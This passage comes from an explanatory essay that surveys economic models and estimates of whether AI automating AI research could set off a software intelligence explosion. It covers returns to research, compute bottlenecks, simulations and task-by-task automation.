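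For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress, and they used the number of paper authors as their measure of research effort. They started with a very wide range of possible values of *r*, centred on 1, and used the average rate to narrow it.

| Field | Estimate of *r* | 90 percent interval | Simple ratio of growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 0.83 | about 0.6 to 1.1 | 2.4 |
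| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.66 |
| Solving logic puzzles (SAT) | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.51 |

Only the chess estimate is below 1, and chess is also the only field with a detailed record. The other four estimates stay fairly close to the simple ratio, which was badly wrong for chess. If the ratio were equally wrong for computer vision, *r* would be about 0.5. Chess may be unusual, though, because its record includes a sudden jump in 2020, when the developers added a neural network.

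Some of the data are also very rough. Erdil and colleagues based the rate of progress for logic puzzles on one sentence in another paper's abstract, which said that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware. They combined this with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, added language models and again counted papers. They estimated an *r* of 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models, with wide uncertainty. These estimates are the main evidence behind Chan and colleagues' example in which each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the last. That ratio corresponds to an *r* of about 1.65 if $\lambda$ is 1.

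### A second estimate for language models

AI companies publish little of their work, so papers are a poor measure of their research. Ho and Whitfill therefore also made an estimate using data on OpenAI. From 2022 to 2025, the company's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Combining the two, with a weight of two-thirds on compute because that is roughly its share of research spending, gives research effort that grew about 3.2-fold a year. They assumed that *A* grew threefold a year. Dividing the logarithm of *A*'s growth rate by the logarithm of effort's growth rate gives an *r* of about 0.95.

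This is half their estimate from papers, and it falls on the other side of the threshold. It also depends directly on the growth rate of *A*, for which published estimates differ widely:

| Growth in *A* per year | Implied *r* |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, small training runs) | 0.35 |
| 2.1-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023) | 0.64 |
| 3-fold (Ho and colleagues, 2024) | 0.95 |
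| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues, 2025) | 1.6 |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI's best guess) | 2.0 |

Epoch AI argues that earlier analyses made two errors with opposite effects. They used too low a rate of software progress, which made an explosion look less likely than it should have. They also ignored innovations that help only with more compute, which made an explosion on a fixed stock of chips look too likely. The first point supports the lower rows of the table, and the second supports the upper rows.

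### What counts as research effort

All of these estimates need a number for research effort, and any number leaves something out. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, which let information skip past layers of a neural network. Computer vision researchers made them popular, and the transformer's designers then used them for language. Counting language papers or OpenAI's staff would miss that vision research.

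Such omissions probably make *r* look too low. Staff and compute have probably grown more slowly in universities than in AI companies, so including universities would reduce the measured growth in effort, and the same progress would then have come from fewer doublings. Erdil and colleagues point out that the omissions matter most in young fields, where a narrow group of specialists can grow much faster than the wider community because it starts from almost nothing.

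Growth in compute could bias the estimates upward. Companies ran more and larger experiments every year while they were hiring, so a calculation that counts only people attributes the effect of the added compute to the researchers. Compute does not grow in the test case. Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so researchers could still run more experiments on the same chips. Ho and Whitfill's calculation for OpenAI does count compute, but the simplest correction for a fixed supply of compute cuts all of their estimates to a third, which puts them below 1.

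Rapid progress may also attract researchers to a field, so their number could rise along with progress without having caused it. In chess, Erdil and colleagues looked for a way to separate this effect from the effect of researchers on progress, but did not find one.

A more basic problem with the figures for the US economy is that productivity and research effort both rose so smoothly that it is hard to tell how one affected the other. Their correlation is 0.974, so 67 years of data contain about as much information as three independent observations would. When Erdil and colleagues refitted the model, they could not rule out that research effort, as Bloom and colleagues measured it, had no effect on productivity. The evidence for an *r* of 0.32 therefore depends heavily on the prior belief that more research produces more progress, though few people would doubt that belief.

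### Adjusting *r* for the test case

Even a perfect estimate from past data would need adjusting, because an intelligence explosion would differ from the past in several ways. Eth and Davidson raised the software estimates to between 1 and 4 because those estimates mostly cover training efficiency, while AI also improves through better use of finished models and through new capabilities. They then halved the range, to between 0.5 and 2, because hardware would no longer be growing.

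In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden did the same calculation step by step:

| Step | *r* after the step |
|---|---|
| Start from the estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI: multiply by 2 | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and tools add further gains: multiply by 1.45 | 4 |
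| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get new scales of hardware to explore: multiply by 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Ideas get harder to find by 2030: subtract 0.5 | 1.2 |

The factor of 9/16 comes from two measurements of progress in image recognition. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every 9 months as hardware grew. OpenAI measured progress towards a fixed level of performance and found a doubling every 16 months. Davidson and Houlden use the slower rate as a guide to progress when hardware stays the same.

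The factor of 2 for capability matters most. If AI training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train a model with twice the effective compute. The factor is the number of times the company would have to double its copies of the old model to get the same benefit. Davidson and Houlden estimated 1.7 doublings from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. Without this factor, the final estimate would be 0.6 instead of 1.2, and progress would slow down. With the factor included, starting from Ho and Whitfill's 1.89 for language models instead of 1.4 would raise the final estimate to about 1.6.

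Davidson and Houlden therefore treat 1.2 as the middle of a wide range, from 0.4 to 3.6, which implies a probability of about 60 percent that progress speeds up after AI takes over research.

### Simulating the explosion

Davidson and Houlden then simulated what happens after AI has taken over all AI research and compute stops growing. They ran the simulation many times, drawing four numbers at random each time:

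- **The initial speed-up.** This is how much faster software improves as soon as AI takes over, compared with 2020 to 2024. The range is 2 to 32, with a median of 8.
- **The returns to research.** This is the adjusted *r*, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and a median of 1.2.
- **The distance to the limits of software.** This is how far efficiency can rise before no further improvement is possible. The range is 6 to 16 factors of ten, with a median of 11.
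- **The returns to parallel work.** This is how many times the pace of progress doubles when the number of AI researchers doubles. The range is 0.15 to 0.6, with a median of 0.3.

The estimate of the initial speed-up assumes that 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, replace each human researcher, which gives 900 times as much labour. Five surveyed AI researchers expected overall progress to become 2 to 20 times as fast, which corresponds to roughly a tenfold speed-up in software. A simple economic model gave a 15-fold speed-up. Davidson and Houlden chose a more cautious median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems will already have found some of the easy improvements.

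They measured the results in years of recent AI progress. Since they attribute half of recent progress to software and half to compute, it takes six years of software progress to match three years of overall progress through software alone. In 57 percent of the simulations, AI made at least three years of overall progress in one year, and in 18 percent it made at least ten.

The feedback loop explains surprisingly little of this. Suppose that the initial speed-up simply continued, with no acceleration or slowdown. The range for the initial speed-up would then produce these probabilities by itself:

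| Outcome | Full simulation | Initial speed-up only |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of progress within one year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years of progress within one year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years of progress within four months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years of progress within four months | 12% | 0% |

Over a year, the runs that accelerate and the runs that slow down roughly cancel out, so the headline results depend mostly on the guess about the initial speed-up. The returns to research matter much more for short bursts. No initial speed-up in the range is large enough to deliver ten years of progress in four months, so only runs that accelerate achieve this.

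The median case also accelerates only briefly. With all four numbers at their medians, software at first improves 8 times as fast as it did recently. The pace peaks at nearly 11 times the recent rate after about five months, then declines. The first year brings a little over four years of progress, compared with four years if the pace had stayed at 8 times the recent rate.

Davidson and Houlden got similar results in versions of the simulation where AI takes over the research gradually and where each generation of AI needs a new training run. They warn against putting much trust in the exact numbers, and say the simulation does not account for a new approach to AI that changes how progress works. Without such an approach, they do not expect 30 years of progress in a year.

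### How far software can improve

Acceleration is brief in the median case because of how Davidson and Houlden model the limits of software. The basic Jones model has no limits, so an *r* above 1 would take *A* to infinity. They instead reduce *r* by the same amount with each doubling, so that it reaches zero at the limit. If *r* starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 a sixth of the way to the limit, counted in doublings. If the limit is at the median distance, training is by then only about 70 times as efficient. If *r* started at 2.4, progress would keep accelerating for more than half of the way.

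To estimate the distance, they compare AI training with human learning. They assume that training the first AI that can do all AI research takes about $10^{28}$ operations. By one estimate, a human brain performs about $10^{24}$ operations during a lifetime of learning. Training could then become about 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning, though they allow for a factor of anywhere from 100 to a million.

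They think that AI could go much further, because human learning is far from ideal. A brain has perhaps $10^{14}$ connections but, at one piece of information per second, takes in only about a billion pieces in 30 years. Under the Chinchilla law, which calls for about 20 tokens per parameter, a system that size would need vastly more data. Experts also spend only part of their lives studying their subject, often from poor materials, and each connection in the brain can learn only from activity near it. They multiplied rough guesses for such factors and got a further improvement by a factor of between $10^4$ and $10^{14}$, then lowered the upper figure to $10^{10}$ because some of the factors may overlap.

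This is the weakest part of the simulation, as Davidson and Houlden acknowledge. The largest past gain they cite is a hundredfold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2. Nobody knows whether the Chinchilla ratio applies to brains. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software intelligence explosion could raise efficiency by more than a factor of ten.

Eth and Davidson reply that there is no good reason for the limit to be just above human level. Being the first species on Earth able to do science does not make humans the most capable learners possible. I think this is a good reason to expect some room for improvement, but it is not evidence about how quickly *r* would fall along the way. Returns could drop below 1 long before software reached its limits, and the simulation's straight-line decline is only one possibility.

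Eth and Davidson expect *r* to be higher if AI takes over research soon than if it does so decades from now, because software gets closer to its limits every year.

### Beyond the range of the data

Economists developed the Jones model for situations in which research effort and productivity grow by a few percent a year. Full automation would push growth far outside that range. According to Chan and colleagues, even the current pace of efficiency improvements would increase the automated workforce 100-fold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

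The model also has no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. With $\lambda$ at 0.6, a million times as many researchers would immediately make progress about 4,000 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill find this implausible, because researchers still have to wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. They describe an alternative model by the economist Phil Trammell, in which the current quality of software limits how much extra research can achieve. A sudden increase in researchers cannot produce a sudden jump in software quality in this model, but its parameters are harder to estimate.

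Another problem is that the basic model treats every improvement as more copies of the same AI. Unlimited copies of GPT-2 would be little use for AI research, whereas one much more capable system might make discoveries that no number of weaker ones could. Davidson and Houlden try to convert between efficiency and capability gains by applying a factor of 2 for capability, while Tadepalli gives the two separate conditions. Ho and Whitfill say that there is very little data on the conversion rate, and that correcting for it could raise or lower *r*. A more intelligent researcher might be worth a great many ordinary ones, but intelligence has probably risen much more slowly than effective compute.

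Eth and Davidson defend the formula mainly by pointing to similar patterns elsewhere. The costs of transistors and solar panels fell by a roughly constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, in some cases for decades. There is also a theoretical reason to expect this pattern. If a field has many separate problems whose difficulty varies enormously, researchers solve the easy ones first, and each doubling of total effort produces roughly the same number of new solutions. Each solution might then improve software by a certain percentage. Eth and Davidson nevertheless list the formula among the places where a mistake could overturn their conclusions.

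Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from the existing data, and that experiments would now teach them more. For example, an experimenter could randomly give some researchers more compute than others and compare how many improvements they find. This would measure the effect of compute without relying on historical data, in which staff and compute grew together. But testing whether the improvements also work in the largest models would take a training run of that size, which very few organisations can afford.

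## Compute and time for experiments

The simplest form of the Jones model has one input, research labour. But AI researchers also need chips, because the only reliable way to learn whether a new training method works is to train models with it. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to training that did not directly produce a public model.

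In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calls a shortage of compute the best objection to a software intelligence explosion. The objection is that millions of AI researchers could propose ideas and write code, but they would share the same chips. At first they could speed up progress by wasting less compute on badly designed experiments. After that, progress would depend on how many experiments the chips could run. Ideas also get harder to find, so each advance would take more experiments than the last, and progress would slow.

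### How far labour can replace compute

Economists describe this kind of limit with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, σ:

$$F = \left[\gamma K^{\rho} + (1-\gamma)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

*K* is research compute and *L* is research labour, human or artificial. *F* is the resulting research effort, which replaces *R* in the Jones equation. The weight $\gamma$ sets how much compute matters at the start. When $\sigma$ is 1, the formula becomes $K^{\gamma}L^{1-\gamma}$.

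Suppose *K* and *L* both start at 1 with equal weights, and labour then grows without limit while compute stays fixed. If σ is 2/3, ρ is −0.5, so the labour term shrinks towards zero and *F* approaches $0.5^{-2} = 4$. An unlimited supply of researchers, however clever, could do research only four times as fast as today's staff. The ceiling is 32 times if σ is 5/6 and 1,024 times if σ is 10/11, and there is no ceiling if σ is 1 or above.

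| σ | Speed with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With a million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 5/6 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 10/11 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,000 | none |

Researchers at Epoch AI raised this form of the objection, using an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. That estimate implies a ceiling of five or six times today's pace. According to Forethought, other estimates from the wider economy run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which puts the ceiling between 2 and 100 times today's.

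The ceiling also depends on the weights. Raising compute's weight from a half to two-thirds lowers the ceiling from 4 to 2.25 at σ = 2/3, and from 32 to about 8 at σ = 5/6.

### When acceleration could last

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) put this formula into the Jones equation to study when AI that fully replaces human researchers would cause explosive growth with a fixed stock of chips.

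If σ is above 1, labour can eventually stand in for compute, and the condition for accelerating growth is that the returns to research, *r*, exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, one percent more labour adds only $1-\gamma$ percent to research effort, so $(1-\gamma)r$ has to exceed 1. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and growth could keep accelerating only if ideas got easier to find as software improved. But then a human team of fixed size would also speed up for ever, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

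Ho and Whitfill's correction for fixed compute uses the middle case. A company that divides its budget sensibly spends on each input in proportion to that input's elasticity, since otherwise it could get more research by moving money from one to the other. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, so compute's share was 59 percent. Counting only research staff, and a broader set of research costs, raises the share to about 75 percent. Ho and Whitfill's weight of two-thirds is the average of the two. One percent more labour on the same chips then adds a third of a percent to research effort, which cuts the returns to AI labour to a third:

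| Basis of the estimate | *r* | *r* with compute fixed | Time for each doubling, compared with the last: uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers on language models | 1.89 | 0.63 | 0.72 times | 1.15 times |
| Papers on computer vision | 1.26 | 0.42 | 0.87 times | 1.38 times |
| OpenAI's staff and compute | 0.95 | 0.32 | 1.04 times | 1.65 times |

The last two columns use λ = 1, where λ is the exponent for parallel work. After the correction, progress accelerates only if the original *r* is above 3. Among the software estimates, only the one for logic-puzzle solvers is that high, and it is based on very rough data. Tadepalli leaves experiment compute out of the simulations but warns that it could be a strong complement to labour.

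A low corrected *r* still allows a large initial jump in the pace of progress. If labour's weight is a third, a thousand times as many researchers would at first make progress ten times as fast, but the pace would then decline.

### What four companies bought

Whitfill and Wu made the only direct attempt so far to estimate σ for AI research. They used 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. For each observation, they estimated the number of staff, the average wage, the price of compute and the amount of research compute.

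The estimates of σ come from how companies responded to prices. Suppose researchers' wages double relative to the price of compute. A company that can easily use compute in place of people will buy much more compute per researcher. With a σ of 2.58, a company would buy six times as much compute per researcher as before, and with a σ of 0.5 only 1.4 times as much. If σ were zero, the mix would not change.

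The estimate depends on what counts as the input. Using raw compute, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Using the number of experiments the company could run at the scale of its largest models, they estimated it at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. σ can't be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

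The gap comes from a difference in prices. The price of a given amount of computation fell sharply relative to wages, and companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose, as happens when compute can substitute for labor. But training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper, so the price of one frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on these experiments, as happens when labor cannot replace them.

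Whitfill and Wu offer one reason to doubt the raw-compute estimate. If raw compute were the right input, allowing for the size of training runs should not have changed σ, but it changed σ greatly. However, if both versions are wrong, adding that variable could have made the estimate worse.

The data are thin in either case. The research compute figure comes from a single press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year, so the number of frontier-sized experiments is constant by assumption. The ratio is also hard to reconcile with the estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments. One commenter calculated that the method puts OpenAI's research compute spending at about $30 million, when the company spent around $1 billion. Whitfill and Wu replied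 that such an error leaves σ unchanged as long as its size is unrelated to relative prices, but nobody can check whether that condition holds.

Their robustness tests mostly gave the same pattern. The frontier-experiments estimates stayed between −0.77 and 0.13. The raw-compute estimates stayed above 1 except in one variant, which calculated compute prices differently and gave 0.89. With equal weights, an estimate of 0.89 implies a ceiling of around 300 times today's pace, but its standard error is 0.10, so the true value could be 1.

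The method also assumes that companies choose the cheapest mix of people and chips. Another commenter guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its output by 50 percent and doubling its chips by only 18 percent, even though the company spends more on chips. If that guess is even roughly right, spending is a poor guide to how useful each input is.

According to Infobae, METR's more recent review of Anthropic saw no sign that compute, data or algorithms would block progress over the following 12 months, but METR was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the review. Little of the review is public, and the blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

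Anthropic staff reported being about 12 times as productive with the best internal model, according to The Indian Express, while the company's models improved only about twice as fast as before. A compute bottleneck would produce such a gap. If labour has a weight of a third, so that the pace of progress rises with the cube root of labour, 12 times the labour gives 2.3 times the pace. But METR treated the staff figures as very weak evidence, because they came from casual polls and one person's speed-up does not carry over to a whole company.

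### Must experiments grow with training runs?

Most of the disagreement is about how large an experiment must be for researchers to learn anything from it about the largest models. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Based on the limited data available, they think a software intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as training runs grow, but they say it is unclear whether experiments need this.

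Davidson argues that the real input is the number of experiments, and that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for each experiment on a model of a given capability. Doubling software efficiency would then double both the number of researchers and the number of experiments, so research effort would double whatever the value of σ. The condition for acceleration would return to *r* > 1, without Ho and Whitfill's correction.

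This argument fails if experiments have to be near frontier size. Better algorithms let a company train a more capable model on the same chips, but an experiment on that model takes the same share of the chips as before. Algorithms that help only at large scale make it more likely that experiments have to be this large, although Epoch AI thinks automated researchers might plausibly overcome the problem.

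Davidson replies that the world's stock of AI chips has grown much more slowly than the largest training runs, so the number of frontier-sized experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years. Algorithmic progress did not slow down over that time. A commenter objected that the number each company can run may be what matters. A company that used to spend $1 million on a model and now spends $100 million can still put half that amount into 500 experiments, each a thousandth the size of the main run. Davidson suspects that companies have scaled up their largest runs faster than their total compute, but is not confident.

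Even if size matters, there are two ways around the limit. One is to learn more from small experiments, which Whitfill and Wu include as a factor in their formula. If researchers can extrapolate from runs a thousandth of the size, they can do a thousand times as many. A fixed factor doesn't affect whether progress accelerates, but one that kept rising as AI improved would have the same effect as reducing the compute each experiment needs. Researchers already use scaling laws to extrapolate from small models, and Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly improve the method.

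The other way is to stop making models more capable for a while. A company could use each gain in efficiency to train equally capable models with less compute, which would also reduce the compute needed for frontier-sized experiments. It would build up an enormous, inexpensive workforce of these models and only later use it to develop a better one.

But experiments consist mostly of training, while AI systems doing research use chips for inference, and training and inference efficiency may not improve together. Commenters on Whitfill and Wu's analysis worked through a version that treats the two efficiencies separately. When σ is below 1, the input that improves more slowly limits the rate of progress. Progress can still accelerate if the returns to research are high enough for both kinds of efficiency.

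If efficient algorithms make experiments cheaper, the effective price of research compute fell further than Whitfill and Wu's raw-compute version assumes. The same purchases would then reflect a weaker response to a larger price drop, so σ would be lower than 2.58. This argument weakens the best evidence that σ is above 1, but it also makes σ much less important.

### Does the formula fit AI research?

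The history of AI is hard to reconcile with a σ far below 1. One commenter on Davidson's note estimated that the compute available for AI experiments had varied by about eight orders of magnitude over 13 years, and research labour by three or four. If compute grew 10,000 times more than labour and σ were 2/3, compute's share of spending, relative to labour's, should have fallen a hundredfold. A company that began with an even split would now spend about 1 percent of its research budget on chips, but OpenAI's share is well over half.

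Davidson found this argument persuasive against a σ below 5/6, but only if the input is raw compute. The number of frontier-sized experiments has changed far less than the amount of compute, so the number of experiments could have been a bottleneck all along. Companies would then have to spend more on chips every year to keep that number constant.

The same commenter imagined a company with OpenAI's chips but with researchers who think ten times as slowly, the best of them only as good as OpenAI's median. That company would surely make progress much more slowly, perhaps ten times. It would be a strange coincidence if better researchers helped that much up to exactly the present human level and hardly at all beyond it. Davidson thinks this is probably the strongest argument against the frontier-experiments version, though a sceptic could accept the coincidence. Researchers already ask for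 more compute, which suggests that they are closer to being limited by it than the imaginary company's researchers would be.

Forethought gives further reasons not to trust estimates of σ from other industries. These estimates typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas the test case changes it by many orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise production around the input that has become plentiful, but fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise research in days or weeks. Manufacturing also has no clear equivalent of running a smaller experiment, or of stopping one early when it is obviously failing.

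The estimates from other industries also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas automated researchers would become smarter and faster too. In a survey Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one. Better researchers choose better experiments, so they get more from the same chips. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but no amount of talent could produce a sixfold gain if σ were 2/3 with equal weights.

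In principle, labour can replace compute completely, because enough AI systems could work through the calculations of an experiment themselves. This does not help in the test case, because those systems would use far more of the same chips than the experiment would.

Davidson concludes that σ is most likely between 5/6 and 1, which would mean that compute holds back an explosion only in its later stages. Even so, he gives only a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute rises 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

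Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive. They suggest a trial like the one Ho and Whitfill proposed, but in which research teams get random amounts of labour as well as compute. A cheaper version would use AI labour. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The survey would be good for estimating the weights but almost useless for estimating σ. With equal weights, doubling the researchers makes progress 1.37 times as fast if σ is 2/3, 1.41 times if it is 1 and 1.46 times if it is 2, and no manager can judge such small differences. With a thousand times the labour, progress is 4, 32 and 266 times as fast for the same values of σ, so a useful trial would have to give a small team a huge amount of AI labour while holding its chips fixed.

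### The time that training takes

Experiments would take time even with unlimited chips. Some can start only after others have finished, and training runs for the largest models can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. They treat time as a limit separate from compute, which could slow progress even if each generation brings a larger improvement than the one before.

In their example of an explosion, where each doubling of efficiency takes 76 percent as long as the last, the third doubling takes less than three months. The ninth and all later doublings together take just over two months, less time than one training run takes. So the example works only if AI researchers can benefit from new software without waiting for a full run to finish.

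Developers can keep improving a finished model with further training or better tools. Making it cheaper to run also lets them run more copies as AI workers without a new training run. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far such approaches can go.

Companies could also train for less time. With a fixed set of chips, effective compute is proportional to *A* multiplied by the length of the run. If *A* has risen fourfold since the last model, a company can match that model in a quarter of the time, or train one with twice the effective compute in half the time. Cutting a run from three months to one day would reduce effective compute by a factor of about 90, which would take six to seven doublings of *A* to make up. The company would face this reduction only once, and each later generation would arrive far sooner.

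### Predictions for the test case

Suppose that AI takes over with a thousand times the research labour of today's staff, that *r* is 1.5 and λ is 1, and that compute has a weight of two-thirds. Software efficiency has recently tripled every year. The formula then gives these results:

| σ | Speed-up on the first day | Progress in the first year if experiments stay as costly | If experiments get cheaper as fast as *A* rises |
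|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 2.2 times | 1.3 years' worth, and slowing | infinite after 15 months |
| 5/6 | 4.2 times | 2 years' worth, and slowing | infinite after 8 months |
| 1 | 10 times | 4 years' worth, and slowing | infinite after 3 months |
| 2 | 126 times | infinite after 8 days | infinite after 8 days |

If σ is below 1 and experiments need a lot of compute, there is no explosion in either sense. The pace of progress returns to today's level after about nine months if σ is 2/3, and after about 14 months if it is 5/6. If σ is 1, progress also slows from the first day, but the initial jump in pace is large enough to produce four years of software progress in one year.

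If the compute needed per experiment falls as fast as algorithmic efficiency improves, an *r* of 1.5 makes progress accelerate at every σ in the table. A low σ only delays the explosion by about a year.

None of the infinities would happen, because the formula leaves out training runs, experiments that have to wait for each other, and any limit to how good software can get. The eight days at a σ of 2, for example, are less than a tenth of the time one large training run takes now. A λ below 1 would also shrink every speed-up in the table.

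## Automating research task by task

Research at an AI company consists of many tasks, including writing code, monitoring training runs, interpreting results and deciding what to try next. AI does not learn them all at once, but the formulas for research compute treat labour as a single quantity that AI either supplies or doesn't. If AI writes the code in minutes but people still need two weeks to settle on a good idea, the project takes at least two weeks.

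The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built a theory of growth on this observation in 2019. In their theory, production requires many tasks that are poor substitutes for one another, and machines gradually take them over. As machines improve at their tasks, the tasks that people still do make up a growing share of the cost and increasingly limit how fast output grows. Economists call this the Baumol effect. The usual example is a string quartet, which takes as many musicians and minutes to perform as it did two hundred years ago, even though factories have become far more productive. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies the theory to research, where AI's effect on a field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are.

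### The ceiling set by human tasks

Tadepalli applies the same theory to AI research. AI can do a share α of the tasks, and only people can do the rest. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how far extra work on one task can make up for too little work on another. Tadepalli's central value for σ is 0.61.

Suppose that AI labour were unlimited. The whole human staff could then move to the tasks that AI can't do. If AI did half of the tasks, each remaining task would get twice as many people, and research output would double even if no task could make up for another. With σ at 0.61 it can rise further, because plentiful work partly compensates for scarce work. For example, a team that is short of good judgement can run many extra experiments and still find some of what better choices would have found. The ceiling on research output is

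$$R_{max} = \frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

where *L* is the output of the human staff working alone. With σ at 0.61, the exponent is 2.56. Automating half of the tasks therefore allows at most a 6-fold gain, and automating 90 percent allows at most about a 370-fold gain.

With a limited amount of AI labour, Tadepalli's formula gives these gains over the staff working alone:

| Share of tasks automated | AI labour 10 times the staff's | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
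|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 | 207 | 367 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 959 | 134,000 |

When AI does half of the research tasks, raising AI labour from 10 to 1,000 times the human staff's increases output by only about a third. Raising the share of automated tasks from 90 to 99 percent adds no output when AI labour is just ten times the staff's, because there is too little AI labour to spread over the extra tasks.

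The ceiling depends heavily on σ. With half of the tasks automated, it rises from 2-fold to 59-fold as σ goes from 0 to 0.83, the range Tadepalli considers.

### Two conditions for an explosion

Tadepalli's conditions for a software intelligence explosion follow from the two limits in the table. Let *Q* be the general level of AI technology and *R* be research output. Under the Jones equation, the percentage growth rate of *Q* is proportional to $R^{\lambda}/Q^{\beta}$, so this rate rises only if *R* grows faster than $Q^{\beta/\lambda}$.

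With staff and chips fixed, better technology raises *R* in two ways. Efficiency, meaning the research output that a chip delivers on automated tasks, grows as $Q^{\eta}$. Capability also improves, so the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks as $Q^{-\mu}$.

Research output can't exceed the combined labour of people and AI, which in the long run grows as $Q^{\eta}$. Acceleration therefore requires $\eta > \beta/\lambda$. Research output also can't exceed the ceiling set by the human-only tasks, which grows as $Q^{\mu/(1-\sigma)}$, so acceleration requires $\mu/(1-\sigma) > \beta/\lambda$ too. Tadepalli writes the two requirements as returns:

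$$r_E = \frac{\lambda\eta}{\beta} > 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad r_C = \frac{\lambda\mu}{(1-\sigma)\beta} > 1$$

Efficiency returns, $r_E$, are the number of times AI labour doubles when cumulative research doubles once. Capability returns, $r_C$, are the number of times the ceiling doubles for the same doubling of research. In the long run, research output grows at the slower of the two rates, so an explosion happens if and only if both returns exceed 1.

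For example, if λ is 1, β is 0.5 and σ is 0.61, each doubling of *Q* has to raise AI labour by more than 41 percent and cut the human-only share of tasks by more than 13 percent.

If efficiency soars but people still have to do a tenth of the tasks, research output levels off near 370 times its starting level while ideas keep getting harder to find, so growth slows. If AI instead keeps learning new tasks but never gets more efficient, the same chips supply the same amount of AI labour, spread over more tasks. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth for automated researchers. A research population of fixed size can't sustain exponential growth when each idea is harder to find than the last, whatever range of tasks it can do.

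Aghion and his co-authors emphasised full automation as the condition for explosive growth. Tadepalli's condition is weaker in one respect, since the human-only share just has to shrink fast enough and never reaches zero. Whenever both conditions hold, *Q* also becomes infinite in finite time, so the strict and loose definitions of an explosion coincide in this model.

### Calibrating the conditions

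Tadepalli estimates each return by dividing a rate of progress by the growth rate of research staff at leading AI companies, with both rates in logarithms. The staff grows about 2.4-fold a year.

Tadepalli's preferred measure of efficiency is the falling price of running open models that reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. After allowing for better hardware, this suggests that efficiency improves 3.2-fold a year. Because that estimate covers few models over a short period, Tadepalli pools it with three estimates of training efficiency to get 2.5-fold a year.

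Nobody has a full list of the tasks in AI research, so Tadepalli measures capability with METR's time horizon, assuming that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. Tadepalli then estimates how much work consists of tasks longer than a given length, using the time people needed for the 96 tasks in METR's suite. On this estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining human-only work. Horizons have grown about sevenfold a year since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of the doublings in that period to better software.

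| | Central estimate | 95 percent interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

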